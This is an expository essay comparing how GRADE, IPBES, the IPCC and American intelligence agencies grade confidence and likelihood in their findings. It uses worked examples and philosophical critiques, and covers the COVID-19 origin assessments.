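Medical reviewers who use GRADE have less freedom to choose a starting level. GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, which compare people who received a treatment with people who did not, normally starts at low because the two groups may have differed before treatment.

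Reviewers then look for reasons to move the rating. They can lower it for:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies
- inconsistency between results
- indirectness, where the studies covered different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in question
- imprecision, where there are too few data to narrow down the effect
- publication bias

A serious problem lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious one lowers it by two. Reviewers can raise the rating, mostly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than produced it. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, people who say they used GRADE should have considered each of these points explicitly.

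Raising a rating is deliberately difficult. A higher rate of lung cancer among heavier smokers than lighter ones supports the view that smoking causes the disease. But *GRADE GUIDANCE 38* requires reviewers to check whether this pattern is credible, especially whether researchers analysed it properly and whether some other difference between the groups explains it. If the pattern is credible, reviewers may raise the rating by only one level, because a hidden difference may remain.

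GRADE also has the most detailed procedure for conflicting studies. Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 3*, define inconsistency as unexplained variability in results. Reviewers list in advance what might make the results differ, such as the patients' age. They then check how far apart the estimates are, how much their confidence intervals overlap and which side of an important threshold each estimate falls on. If one of the listed explanations is credible, they split the evidence and grade each group separately. The evidence that a drug helps might then be rated high certainty for younger patients and low certainty for older ones. If no explanation is credible, they keep one summary and decide whether to lower its rating.

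The threshold matters because the GRADE working group defines certainty of evidence as the certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. Suppose four large trials find that a drug reduces deaths by 5%, 10%, 30% and 35%, each with a narrow margin of error. They all support the claim that the drug reduces deaths, but they conflict over whether it reduces them by at least 20%. *GRADE guidance 36* therefore allows the same evidence to receive different inconsistency ratings for different thresholds or ranges. Before calling evidence conflicting, IPCC authors could likewise check whether a less precise finding would remove the conflict.

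Two panels using GRADE may still disagree about whether an inconsistency is serious, but a reader can find the step where they disagreed, which is an advantage over the IPCC's procedure. GRADE's disadvantage is that its starting level suits questions that randomised trials can answer. Such trials can't be run on the global climate, so most evidence about the future climate would start at "low", however good it was.

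### The biodiversity panel's four boxes

IPBES uses the same two dimensions as the IPCC but has only two ratings for each, and it assigns a descriptive phrase instead of a confidence level.

| | Little or weak evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Established but incomplete | Well established |
| Low agreement | Inconclusive | Unresolved |

"Well established" requires a comprehensive synthesis, or several independent studies that agree. "Established but incomplete" means general agreement based on few studies, or on studies that address the question imprecisely. A finding is "unresolved" if several independent studies reached different conclusions, and "inconclusive" if it rests on speculation or on little or no evidence. In its glossary, IPBES also uses "inconclusive" to acknowledge major gaps in knowledge.

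A minister who reads "unresolved" learns what is wrong with the evidence, whereas one who reads "low confidence" learns only that something is wrong. One flaw in the scheme is that authors may divide the top box further and call their strongest findings "virtually certain", which also means a probability above 99% on the panel's likelihood scale. IPBES insists that the confidence terms are not probabilities, but few readers will guess that when both scales use the same phrase.

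The guide also tells authors to avoid "unresolved" and "established but incomplete" where possible, by rewording findings in terms of what is known. The panel's summary on pollinators does something similar. One message first states that land use change, pesticides and other pressures threaten pollinators, then says that the limits of the data make it hard to link declines to particular causes. That order is clear, and it is fair to readers as long as the second statement is kept. Without it, a government deciding whether to restrict one pesticide would not learn that the pesticide's role in the declines was still uncertain.

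### Intelligence agencies

American intelligence analysts grade their confidence as high, moderate or low. The National Intelligence Council, which writes estimates for all the American intelligence agencies, defined these grades in the published part of its 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. High confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question allows a solid judgment, although the judgment may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources but is not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher grade. Low confidence means that the information is doubtful or fragmentary, or that analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

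ODNI's directive lets analysts base their confidence on the quantity and quality of their sources, the logic of the argument and their own understanding of the topic. It gives them no grid or starting level. The public rarely sees anything like a traceable account, because publishing one could expose the sources.

When agencies disagree, a report can list their grades separately, as ODNI's August 2021 summary on the origins of COVID-19 did. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged with low confidence that the first infection most likely came from natural exposure to an animal infected with the virus or a close relative of it. One agency judged with moderate confidence that it most likely came from a laboratory-associated incident, and analysts at three others could not settle on either explanation. In January 2025 the CIA, which had been undecided, judged with low confidence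 that a research-related origin was more likely.

Readers could see that the agencies disagreed and how firmly each held its view. A single grade for the whole group would have hidden most of this. But readers could not tell from "low confidence" whether an agency had too few reports, contradictory reports or sources it did not trust.

### Few studies and conflicting studies

A coastal ministry might face this problem with two ways of protecting villages from storms. For artificial reefs, there is one small observational study, which found less damage, and most specialists consider the result plausible but have not looked into it. For planted dunes, there are twelve sound observational studies from different places. Six found less damage and six found no difference. Here is how the four procedures might grade the claim that each measure reduces damage:

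| Procedure | Reefs | Dunes |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC confidence level | Low | Low |
| IPCC summary terms | Limited evidence, medium agreement | Medium evidence, low agreement |
| GRADE | Very low (lowered for imprecision) | Very low (lowered for inconsistency) |
| IPBES | Inconclusive | Unresolved |
| American intelligence | Low | Low |

For the reefs, the ministry should pay for another study or a small trial. It has only one result so far, so it would learn a good deal from a second, whatever the outcome.

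The twelve studies of the dunes are evenly split, so a thirteenth would only change the count to seven to six. The ministry would do better to ask why the twelve differ. Dunes may hold back high waves but fail when the water stays high for many hours. If so, the existing studies may already show where planting is worthwhile, and the ministry could start next year.

If the ministry read only "low confidence" in both cases, it might commission more research on both and waste half the money. The IPBES terms would prevent this mistake, and so would GRADE's stated reasons if they appeared in the summary. The IPCC could also prevent it by printing the summary terms beside every low or medium confidence level, which would add four words to the sentence.

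### What agreement measures

In the dunes example, the split between the studies lowered both ratings because it made the evidence less consistent and also counted as low agreement. Philosophers who have examined the IPCC's procedure question whether agreement should count separately.

It is hard to say who has to agree. Harris points out that the 2010 guidance does not specify how authors should judge agreement. She quotes a commentary by several of the guidance's writers that describes agreement as consensus across the scientific community and not just within the author team. O'Reilly, in *Uncertainty*, describes it as expert agreement about the evidence. IPBES counts agreement "in the data, literature and amongst experts", but these three can differ. For example, six published papers may all support a finding that half the specialists in the field doubt, if the doubters have not published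 on it.

*"Agreement" in the IPCC Confidence Measure* (Rehg and Staley, 2017) examines how agreement was rated in practice in the Fifth Assessment Report. Rehg and Staley argued that if agreement meant acceptance by the scientific community, a poll of the relevant scientists might be the most efficient way to measure it, but they knew of no such poll in the report. In most of the cases they examined, the rating instead followed how far the conclusions of the relevant publications matched the finding. Inferring the community's opinion from those publications would require assuming either that the teams who published were practically everyone competent to judge or that they represented the best opinion in the field. Rehg and Staley thought both assumptions were disputable.

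Harris goes further, arguing that the evaluation of the evidence should determine the confidence level by itself and that expert judgment belongs inside that evaluation. If agreement means that publications reach the same conclusion, it repeats the consistency that authors have already rated under evidence. If it means consensus among scientists, it ought to follow from the evidence, so some cells of the grid make little sense. She cites Wüthrich, who finds it odd that scientists would disagree about a finding with robust evidence if they base their judgments on that evidence. She worries more about the opposite case, in which scientists agree strongly on the basis of limited evidence. Something other than the evidence must then be producing the consensus, which should arguably make a reader more cautious, yet strong agreement raises confidence on the IPCC's grid.

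The guidance writers' commentary offers an answer to part of this. It distinguishes agreement from consistency, because whether consistent results lead to high agreement depends on their number and quality. Five poor studies may all point the same way without convincing anyone. Harris replies that amount and quality are also part of the evidence rating, so this answer does not separate the two ratings.

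A better defence is that experts can accept the same observations and explain them differently, as the estimators of 1951 could with the military build-up around Yugoslavia. Harris accepts this, but she would treat rival explanations as a fact about the evidence. She also considers limiting the evidence rating to the amount of evidence and leaving everything else to agreement. That would make the two ratings distinct, but consensus would then replace the appraisal of quality and independence that the authors are supposed to make.

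Her case against counting disagreement twice is convincing, but it does not show that authors should stop reporting it. A minister who knows that the evidence is ample and the specialists are divided will not be surprised when two eminent advisers contradict each other. Specialists may also know things that an author team cannot find in print, such as which instrument tends to drift or which laboratory failed to repeat a result. Authors can ask for the reasons behind that knowledge and give it modest weight as another line of evidence. They would then report agreement next to the confidence level, specify whose agreement it is, and not raise the level merely because many people agree.

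Even real agreement on a conclusion can hide disagreement about the reasons. In an example from *Confidence, consensus and aggregation* (Hill, 2023), two experts, Laura and Ray, consider whether an economic change will have only a limited effect on both the labour market and real estate. Suppose Laura puts the chance of a limited effect at 80% for labour and 20% for real estate, while Ray says 20% and 80%. If each treats the two sectors as independent, both arrive at 16% for a limited effect on both (0.8 × 0.2), even though they disagree sharply about each sector. Hill calls such agreement arguably spurious. An author team that asked only for the final figure would record high agreement, so it should also ask how each expert reached that figure.

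### Sources that share data, models or funding

Counting studies exaggerates the evidence when the studies could all be wrong for the same reason. Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If *n* studies are equally precise and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent studies. With a correlation of 0.1, ten studies are worth about five independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth fewer than two, and adding further studies of the same kind can never bring the total above two. The five mangrove studies of one cyclone may be in this position, since anything unusual about that storm affects them all.

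Authors rarely know how correlated the studies are, but they can group them by what they have in common before counting them. Papers that analyse the same data set form one group, and so do forecasts from models that share code or assumptions. The number of groups is usually a better guide to the amount of evidence than the number of papers.

Studies with the same funder can share a bias. If a manufacturer pays for ten trials and chooses a weak comparison treatment for each, the results will all be biased in favor of its product. Averaging them reduces the random error but not the bias. A single trial by someone with no stake in the result may therefore deserve more weight than an eleventh from the manufacturer.

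Models are harder to group, because two models can differ in most respects and still share the simplification that matters. Climate scientists have spent years looking for a good measure of how independent their models are. Harris questions the assumption behind this search, that agreement between models deserves more confidence the more dissimilar they are. She also rejects the common intuition that agreement between models makes a conclusion more likely to be true because it would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. Models can agree because they share an error, and having many of them does not by itself rule that out. If an author team expects the models to be wrong in different ways, it should therefore explain why in its traceable account.

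### More systematic synthesis

All these procedures assume that the assessment team has found the relevant studies, which is becoming harder for the IPCC. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of studies cited in IPCC reports was equal to 60% of the climate literature indexed in one large database at the time of the first assessment, but only about 15% by the sixth. Part of the decline may reflect a preference for better papers. But if a team reads only a small part of the literature and does not record how it chose that part, nobody can tell whether "high agreement" describes the whole field or only the studies the team read.

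A systematic review deals with this by setting the search terms and the rules for including studies in advance, so that another team could repeat the search. Miersch and colleagues would use such a review wherever one exists. It gives authors a better basis for rating the amount and consistency of the evidence, and it shows which studies were left out and why.

Machine learning can make searches on this scale practical. Al Khourdajie describes an approach in which experts label a sample of papers as relevant or irrelevant, a program learns from the labels, and the experts test it on papers it has not seen. Researchers have used such methods to map about 4,000 case studies of climate action in cities and to find regions that few studies cover.

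In September 2025, Al Khourdajie judged that the available AI tools could not critically assess a study's quality or adequately weigh conflicting findings, and a confidence level depends on both. The tools have improved quickly since then, so an assessment body should test current ones before relying on that judgment. It could run them on reviews that experts have already graded and check, for example, whether they notice that five of eight studies describe the same storm.

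## What a confidence level and a likelihood term mean together

Some IPCC findings have both a confidence level and a likelihood term. The Fifth Assessment Report has three such pairs in one sentence about climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The sentence, which Dethier (2023) quotes in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, describes climate sensitivity as "likely" between 1.5°C and 4.5°C (high confidence), "extremely unlikely" below 1°C (high confidence) and "very unlikely" above 6°C (medium confidence).

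The last pair, "very unlikely" with "medium confidence", is the hardest to use. "Very unlikely" means a chance of at most 10%. A planner who worries about 6°C might take "medium confidence" as a reason to raise that 10%, or to keep it and check again after the next few studies. She might also wonder why the authors gave a probability at all if they had only medium confidence in it.

### When the guidance calls for each label

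In their guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues expected authors to use either a confidence level or a likelihood term in most cases, depending on how much the authors could say about the quantity being assessed.

| What the authors can give | What they should report |
|---|---|
| Nothing firm, because the quantity is ambiguous, poorly understood or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement, with no confidence level |
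| The direction of a change | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| An order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence only |
| A probability for an event or outcome | A likelihood term; confidence should be high or very high, and authors need not state it |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles; confidence as in the row above |

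The rules for pairing a confidence level with a probability are not quite consistent. In the IPCC's comparison of its old and new guidance, the working group co-chairs wrote that authors should assign a probability only when confidence is high or very high. The guidance note applies that condition to events and distributions but not to ranges, and it lets authors give probabilities for values outside a range. It also lets them omit the confidence level if it is high or very high, which suggests that they may give a probability with a lower level if they state it. The finding about 6°C is therefore acceptable under the rule for ranges but not under the co-chairs' summary.

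A reader who knows these rules can at least interpret "likely" on its own, because the missing confidence grade must be high or very high. "Likely (medium confidence)" has the same probability range, 66 to 100%, but means that the evidence is weaker. The rules include no guidance on how the reader should account for that difference.

### Confidence as a threshold

The co-chairs' rule allows a probability only when confidence is high, because high confidence shows that there is enough evidence and agreement to base it on.

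Suppose an assessment body writes that a dam will "very likely" overflow within ten years (low confidence). If a likelihood term may be used only when confidence is high enough, this is a drafting error. The body should have removed "very likely" and either reported low confidence in a less precise finding or described the evidence.

This rule stops authors from giving a precise-looking number based on almost no evidence. But the people living below the dam still have to decide whether to move, and without the experts' estimate they will use their own, which is probably worse.

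### Confidence as a second probability

Confidence could also be read as the probability that the likelihood statement is right. The IPCC's 2007 scale defined "high confidence" as about an 8 out of 10 chance of being correct, which encouraged a numerical view of confidence until the 2010 note dropped the numbers.

Some risk researchers think this was a mistake. In *Confident, likely, or both*, Janzwood summarises an objection by Aven and Renn. Many scientists use "probability" to mean a person's degree of belief in a claim. On that view, an author's confidence that a finding is true is already a probability, and it is unclear why the author should not put a number on it.

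We can try this on the dam. Suppose "low confidence" means that there is a 20% chance that the analysis behind "very likely" is sound. If it is sound, the chance of an overflow is 95%. If it is not, suppose the chance is 50%. The overall probability is then

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.59

so the authors should have written "more likely than not". If the chance were only 10% when the analysis is unsound, the overall probability would be 27%, which the IPCC calls "unlikely". The reader of "very likely (low confidence)" cannot do this calculation, because the pair does not include the probability that applies if the analysis is wrong. The authors could do it, and if they mean confidence in this sense they should report the result as one probability.

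### Confidence as a grade of the evidence

Others read the likelihood term as the best estimate and the confidence level as a grade for the evidence behind it. If that evidence is weak, new findings could change the estimate substantially. Janzwood attributes a version of this view to the philosopher Winsberg, who takes confidence to describe how resilient the likelihood estimate is. Winsberg still calls confidence statements probabilistic, but they concern the quality of the analysis, so he does not need to multiply confidence by likelihood.

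A confidence level can show how much a probability estimate might change with new evidence, which the probability alone does not show. For example, engineers might use the record of similar dams to estimate the chance that a type of dam will overflow. Their estimate would be 90% whether 9 of 10 dams had overflowed or 900 of 1,000. If they then learned of two more dams that had not overflowed, the estimate based on 10 dams would fall to 75% (9 of 12), but the one based on 1,000 would barely change (900 of 1,002, or 89.8%).

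On this reading, "very likely (low confidence)" makes sense. The authors' best estimate is above 90%, but they would not be surprised if the next few studies changed it. A government that can wait a year should pay for those studies. If it has to decide today, it has no better estimate to use, although it may want a plan that would still work if the estimate were wrong.

The pair should still make a reader suspicious, because weak evidence rarely supports a range as narrow as 90 to 100%. If the true rate of overflow were 70%, about 15% of samples of 10 dams would include at least 9 that overflowed. A careful team with only ten cases would therefore give a wider range. *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, 2018) makes this trade-off explicit by attaching confidence to the probability range, so that a wider range can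 have a higher grade.

An estimate based on good evidence can also change. We have excellent evidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but once we see it land, the probability becomes 0 or 100%. The confidence level reflects how much we might still learn about the coin, not how much we will learn by watching the toss.

This interpretation fits the 2010 guidance best of the three. It uses the inputs that Mastrandrea and colleagues listed and follows their instruction not to read confidence as a probability. It also explains why someone would want both labels. The threshold rule is compatible with it, since an assessment body can grade the evidence and then withhold probabilities below a certain grade.

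### Which claim the grade belongs to

Even a reader who knows what "medium confidence" means may not know what it applies to. In one sentence of its report on climate impacts, the IPCC wrote that the levels of climate change that would trigger tipping points "remain uncertain" and that the risk of crossing several of them rises with temperature, with "medium confidence" in brackets at the end. In the Future Earth commentary *Medium confusion* (2014), Jon Turney could not tell whether the grade covered both claims or only the second.

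James Painter, who had written a book on how the media report climate risk, told Turney that both labels were necessary. Policymakers may stop worrying if they hear only that a disaster has a low probability, and pay attention if they also hear that scientists have high confidence that it would do great damage. But the confidence in Painter's example concerns the damage, not the probability, so he has described two findings that each need their own label: "A collapse this century is very unlikely. If it happened, it would cause severe damage (high confidence)." Splitting the sentence this way would also have solved Turney's problem.

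### What IPCC authors did with the labels

In 2017 Mach, Mastrandrea and colleagues counted the uncertainty terms in the summaries of the Fourth and Fifth Assessment Reports. They found that authors used more of these terms over time, increasingly preferred confidence levels, and included fewer low-certainty findings in the summaries for policymakers. The physical scientists of Working Group I used likelihood terms more than the other two groups did. Mach and colleagues attributed some of the choices between labels to "somewhat arbitrary working-group and disciplinary preferences".

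*Confident, likely, or both* extended the count to three special reports from 2018 and 2019, including the main text of their chapters. The summaries of the 2007 reports had averaged 4.3 uncertainty terms a page. The two special reports from 2019 had about 11. Nearly all of these were confidence levels:

| Special report | Confidence levels as a share of uncertainty terms in the summary | Evidence and agreement terms |
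|---|---|---|
| Global warming of 1.5°C (2018) | 79.4% | None |
| Climate change and land (2019) | 93.6% | 1.5% |
| Ocean and cryosphere (2019) | 98.5% | 0.5% |

Authors still used evidence and agreement terms in the chapters, but almost none of these terms appeared in the summary. A minister who read only the summary could seldom tell whether there were too few studies or the studies disagreed.

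Low grades nearly disappeared from the summaries too. Janzwood interviewed 14 people, most of whom had helped write the two 2019 reports, and all of them thought a summary should mainly present the most robust knowledge. One author expected governments to ask why they were being told about low-confidence findings at all. So "medium confidence" is close to the lowest grade most policymakers see. They may take it for a middling grade, even though it marks some of the weakest findings in the document.

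The full reports look more cautious. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) counted the terms in the physical science volume of the Fifth Assessment Report and found that the average confidence level was medium and the average likelihood term was "likely" or "unlikely". They called this tone remarkably conservative, given how strongly scientists agree that people are changing the climate. The average is hard to interpret, though, because it depends on which findings the report's authors chose to label. The guidance allows them to state their most certain findings as plain facts, which would lower the average.

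In interviews, Janzwood also found two incompatible ideas of how the labels relate, which Wüthrich had already identified in the reports. Some authors treat the labels as substitutes. One interviewee said that "very confident" and "very likely" represent similar levels of trust that a finding is accurate, and differ only in whether the assessment behind them is qualitative or quantitative. For this author, "very likely (low confidence)" would be a contradiction, like giving the same event probabilities of 95% and 20%.

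Most interviewees understood a likelihood term as the output of a model or statistical analysis, and a confidence level as the authors' judgment of the finding. They might therefore write "very likely (low confidence)" if a model gave a high probability but they distrusted the model.

If authors who see the labels as substitutes distrust a model, they can weaken "very likely" to "likely", while authors who see them as distinct can keep "very likely" and lower the confidence level. A reader who does not know which group wrote a chapter may discount a finding that the authors have already discounted, or fail to discount one that they have not. The team behind the glacier projections in the ocean report dropped likelihood terms when its confidence in the models was not high and wrote "medium confidence" instead, but one of its authors admitted that it had not done so consistently.

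Janzwood recommended that the IPCC officially treat the labels as distinct. A likelihood term would always imply high confidence in the analysis that produced it, and authors would add a confidence level for the finding as a whole. This would remove the contradiction, but readers would have to distinguish confidence in a model from confidence in a conclusion. One interviewee expected combining the scales to mostly confuse writers and readers.

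Mach and colleagues had suggested the simpler solution of replacing the confidence scale with five levels of "scientific understanding" based on evidence and agreement. The Sixth Assessment Report reproduced and credited a diagram from their paper but kept the confidence scale.

### A survey of the experts

Interviews with 14 people cannot show how common each view is. To get a larger sample, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues emailed a survey in 2018 to contributors to the Sixth Assessment Report and its special reports (*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, 2022). Of these contributors, 346 opened the survey, and 210 to 247 answered each question about assigning confidence levels.

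Among physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the guidance, compared with 69% of earth scientists and about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers. However, only 16 physical scientists answered, so the 81% represents 13 people.

The experts gave more weight to evidence than to agreement when they assigned confidence. Only 12% of them declined to give a confidence level when evidence was limited and agreement was low, although the guidance rules one out in that case.

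Kause and colleagues then showed each expert "likely" and "very unlikely", each with high and with medium confidence, and asked for the probability range that best represented the finding. They presented each combination once by itself and once in a sentence from an IPCC report. By the IPCC's definition, the range should not change with the confidence level. This is how often the experts' whole range fell inside the official one:

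| Likelihood term | With high confidence | With medium confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (66–100%) | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely (0–10%) | 42% | 20% |

When the confidence grade was medium, the experts' ranges became wider and moved towards 50%. Many of them therefore let the grade change the probability, much as in the calculation for the dam. They may not have meant to multiply anything, since someone who believes that weak evidence calls for a wider range would give similar answers.

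The test was strict, since it counted a range of 60 to 90% for "likely" as wrong although most of that range lies inside the official one. The IPCC also calls its boundaries fuzzy. Neither the strict scoring nor the fuzzy boundaries can explain the drop from 50% to 18%, because the experts faced the same boundaries at both confidence levels. If people who write for the IPCC adjust the probability when they see "medium confidence", ministers will probably do so too. Kause and colleagues did not test low confidence, so we do not know how experts would interpret "very likely (low confidence)".

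### What the likelihood term itself reports

Dethier found that the IPCC uses "likely" to express more than one kind of probability. We have to know which kind it expresses before we can decide what a confidence level adds to it.

Some likelihood terms come from classical statistics. A classical 90% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value 90% of the time in the long run. This does not mean that a particular interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value. The IPCC relied on two studies with such intervals for its finding that greenhouse gases "likely" contributed between 0.5°C and 1.3°C of warming from 1951 to 2010.

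Other terms come from Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior probability and updates it with evidence. A Bayesian 90% interval does have a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the prior. The estimates of climate sensitivity are Bayesian. But the priors usually come from outside experts or from mathematical conventions, so Dethier argues that the result is not the IPCC authors' own degree of belief either.

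The IPCC sometimes combines Bayesian and classical results. To estimate how much humans had warmed the climate by 2010–2019, it used a Bayesian study (0.89–1.17°C), a classical study (0.92–1.30°C) and a third study (0.94–1.22°C). It gave 0.8 to 1.3°C as the "likely" range because that was the smallest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered all three.

Dethier concludes that a likelihood term expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, as measured by the best available method. This "thin" interpretation lets the IPCC compare studies that use different statistics. He concedes that it makes the practical implications harder to work out, because a government cannot easily weigh costs against a score that is neither a frequency nor anyone's degree of belief.

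If he is right, multiplying a likelihood by a confidence level makes no sense, since the likelihood may not be a probability of the outcome. The confidence level would also matter more, because it would be the only place where the authors give their own judgment. Jebeile and Drouet (2014) had already argued, in *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC*, that the two labels express conflicting methodologies, and asked whether using both could be rationally justified.

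Dethier accepts that a Bayesian might treat a classical interval as a good enough approximation of what she should believe, but he doubts that the IPCC does this. The IPCC's authors do seem to add their own judgment, however. All three studies of recent warming gave 90% intervals, which would qualify as "very likely". The authors called the combined range only "likely", even though it was wider than any of the three intervals. They were probably allowing for errors that the studies might share. If so, the published term is closer to what the authors believe than to a score from a statistical method, and it already reflects some doubt about the evidence. A reader who lowered the probability again because of a medium confidence level would then be counting that doubt twice.

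The guidance defines "likely" as a probability of the outcome, and governments will use it as one. Authors should therefore publish only probabilities they themselves believe, and explain in the traceable account how they got from the studies to the term.

### The origin of COVID-19

The American agencies' findings on the origin of COVID-19 brought these labels to a much larger public. In ODNI's 2021 summary, four agencies favoured natural exposure with low confidence and one favoured a laboratory-associated incident with moderate confidence. By the time of ODNI's June 2023 summary, the Department of Energy had joined the FBI in favouring a laboratory-associated incident, though with low confidence according to press reports. In 2025 the CIA also favoured that explanation with low confidence, and added that both explanations remained plausible.

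Each agency said which explanation it thought more probable and then graded its evidence as weak. Reading "low confidence" as "improbable" would reverse these findings. The CIA would have judged a research-related origin improbable, when it judged it more likely than a natural one, and the four agencies that favoured natural exposure would have rejected natural exposure. Leaving out the grade is also a mistake, because "CIA says virus came from laboratory" makes a weakly supported judgment sound like a discovery.

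Readers also cannot work out which origin is more probable by weighing one judgment with moderate confidence against four with low confidence. The agencies share much of their information, and the confidence levels are not probabilities.

The agencies also gave no probability. "Most likely" and "more likely", which are not terms on the American scale, only rank the explanations, so if there are just two, the favoured one could have a probability of 51% or 95%. If one agency put a laboratory origin at 52% and another at 48%, they would appear on opposite sides of the public debate despite holding almost the same view.

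ODNI's directive requires analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood term in separate sentences, because readers may confuse the two. The 2021 summary nevertheless used "low confidence" and "most likely" together. An agency could avoid the confusion by writing two sentences: "We think one explanation is slightly more probable than the other, at about 55 to 60%. Our evidence is fragmentary, and one credible new report could reverse this judgment."

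## When to accept a wider range for higher confidence

An agency with fragmentary evidence may doubt that the chance of a laboratory origin is between 55 and 60%, yet be quite sure that it is between 30 and 85%. The same evidence supports the wider range more strongly, so the agency can raise its confidence without new research by reporting that range instead. But the wider range extends on both sides of 50%, so it doesn't show which explanation is more probable.

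IPCC authors face the same choice. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, point out that a team might call an outcome "likely" with medium confidence or "more likely than not" with high confidence, and that the guidance notes contain no advice on which to prefer. In its note for the 2007 report, the IPCC told authors not to trivialise a statement just to raise their confidence in it, but the confidence scale was still numerical then.

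### Nested sets of probabilities

Helgeson, Bradley and Hill's 2018 model of the trade-off between a narrow range and high confidence starts from probability functions, which assign a probability to every outcome under discussion. For tomorrow's weather, one function might assign 40% to rain, 5% to snow and 55% to dry weather.

Experts with limited evidence can rarely defend a single function, but they may find some functions more plausible than others. They put the most plausible ones in a set C1. They form C2 by adding some less plausible functions to C1, and C3 by adding still less plausible ones to C2. Each set therefore contains the one before:

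C1 ⊆ C2 ⊆ C3

Each set has a confidence level, and larger sets have higher levels. To report on a hypothesis H, the authors choose a level, look at every function p in the set C for that level, and give the lowest and highest probability they find:

[lowest p(H) in C, highest p(H) in C]

Adding functions to a set can widen this range or leave it unchanged, but cannot narrow it.

In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) explains the link between larger sets and higher confidence by comparing the sets to circles of scientists. The inner circle contains only the leading scientists, the next one all full professors, and the outermost one everyone in the field. A claim deserves limited confidence if only the inner circle is unanimous about it, and much more if the whole field is. Assessors only have to rank the sets, without saying how much more confidence one deserves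 than another. This suits the IPCC, whose confidence levels are also only ranked.

Bradley and colleagues illustrate the model with climate sensitivity. They invented a set of two functions for medium confidence and a set of five, including the first two, for high confidence. One of the two gives a climate sensitivity above 6°C almost no chance and the other just under 10%, so the range at medium confidence is 0 to 10%. Among the other three, the function with the most weight on high values gives 20%, so the range at high confidence is 0 to 20%. The same functions also give ranges for a sensitivity below 1°C:

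| Climate sensitivity | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 6°C | 0–10% | 0–20% |
| Below 1°C | 0–1% | 0–5% |

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report contains only two of these four ranges: "very unlikely" above 6°C with medium confidence, and "extremely unlikely" below 1°C with high confidence. The other two depend on the invented functions. We can't tell from the published findings how the IPCC would have filled those cells, or what it could have said with very high confidence.

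The model also shows which findings follow from others. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill 2025), a set of seminar slides, uses the Sixth Assessment Report's finding that climate sensitivity is "likely" between 2.5 and 4°C (high confidence). If that range has a probability of at least 66%, everything outside it has at most 34%, so a sensitivity above 6°C is "unlikely", also with high confidence. The report could have added that a sensitivity above 6°C was "very unlikely" with medium confidence. The two findings would be consistent, because the second gives a narrower probability range for the same outcome with a lower confidence grade.

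Suppose two teams report with high confidence that next summer is likely to be hot and likely to be dry. Bradley and colleagues note that a reader can accept both statements with high confidence but cannot conclude that a summer that is both hot and dry is likely. If each outcome has a 66% chance, the chance of both could be as low as 32% (66 + 66 − 100).

### A reservoir

Suppose a town asks an assessment team for the chance that its reservoir will run dry next summer. The team makes five estimates, each using all the evidence but different assumptions about rainfall and demand. The two that fit past years best give 10% and 15%. Two others, with less common assumptions, give 8% and 25%. The fifth gives 40% because it allows for a drought worse than any on record, which the team considers improbable but cannot rule out.

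| Set | Estimates in the set | Range to report | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 10%, 15% | 10–15% | Low |
| C2 | 8%, 10%, 15%, 25% | 8–25% | Medium |
| C3 | 8%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 40% | 8–40% | High |

The team could truthfully publish any of the three rows. The model shows how much precision is lost with each step up in confidence, but it doesn't determine which row to publish.

### Can the IPCC use the model?

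*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, another philosopher's reply to Helgeson and colleagues, argues that the IPCC could not apply their model coherently, mainly because it is unclear what the probability functions represent.

Climate sensitivity is a fixed quantity, and the published curves for it are spread out because scientists have incomplete evidence about it. This makes it hard to treat the probability functions in the set as guesses at an objective chance, with confidence as the probability that the set contains the correct one. That interpretation makes sense for a coin of unknown bias, where the result varies from one toss to the next.

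Alternatively, each function might represent what someone could reasonably believe after considering all the evidence. According to the critique, this interpretation is more plausible but has two problems. First, scientists have hardly ever produced such functions. A 2020 study by Sherwood and colleagues was among the first ambitious attempts to combine the different lines of evidence about climate sensitivity, and work on other topics, such as monsoon rainfall, is much less advanced. Second, there is no accepted way to rank the functions. Two scientists can start from different prior probabilities, interpret the same evidence correctly and reach different results, and nobody has shown what principle would place one result in C1 and the other only in C2.

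Authors could avoid the first obstacle by using the curves in published studies, and the critique suggests that Bradley and colleagues had this in mind. But most of those studies cover only part of the evidence, so their highest and lowest values do not limit what someone who knew all of it should believe. Suppose a claim starts with an even chance, and two independent studies would each lower it to 10%. A team that put both results in a set would report 10%. But each study divides the odds by 9, so together they lower the odds from 1:1 to 1:81. The correct probability is therefore about 1.2%, which is outside the range the team would publish.

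The critique also objects to describing confidence as the "weight of evidence". All the functions rest on the same evidence, so a larger set cannot have more evidence behind it than a smaller one. This objection is weaker, because the same evidence can support one claim better than another. A witness who saw a car at dusk may be sure that the paint was dark but unsure that it was navy blue. Helgeson and colleagues also noted that some studies may support a wide range without being precise enough to support a narrow one.

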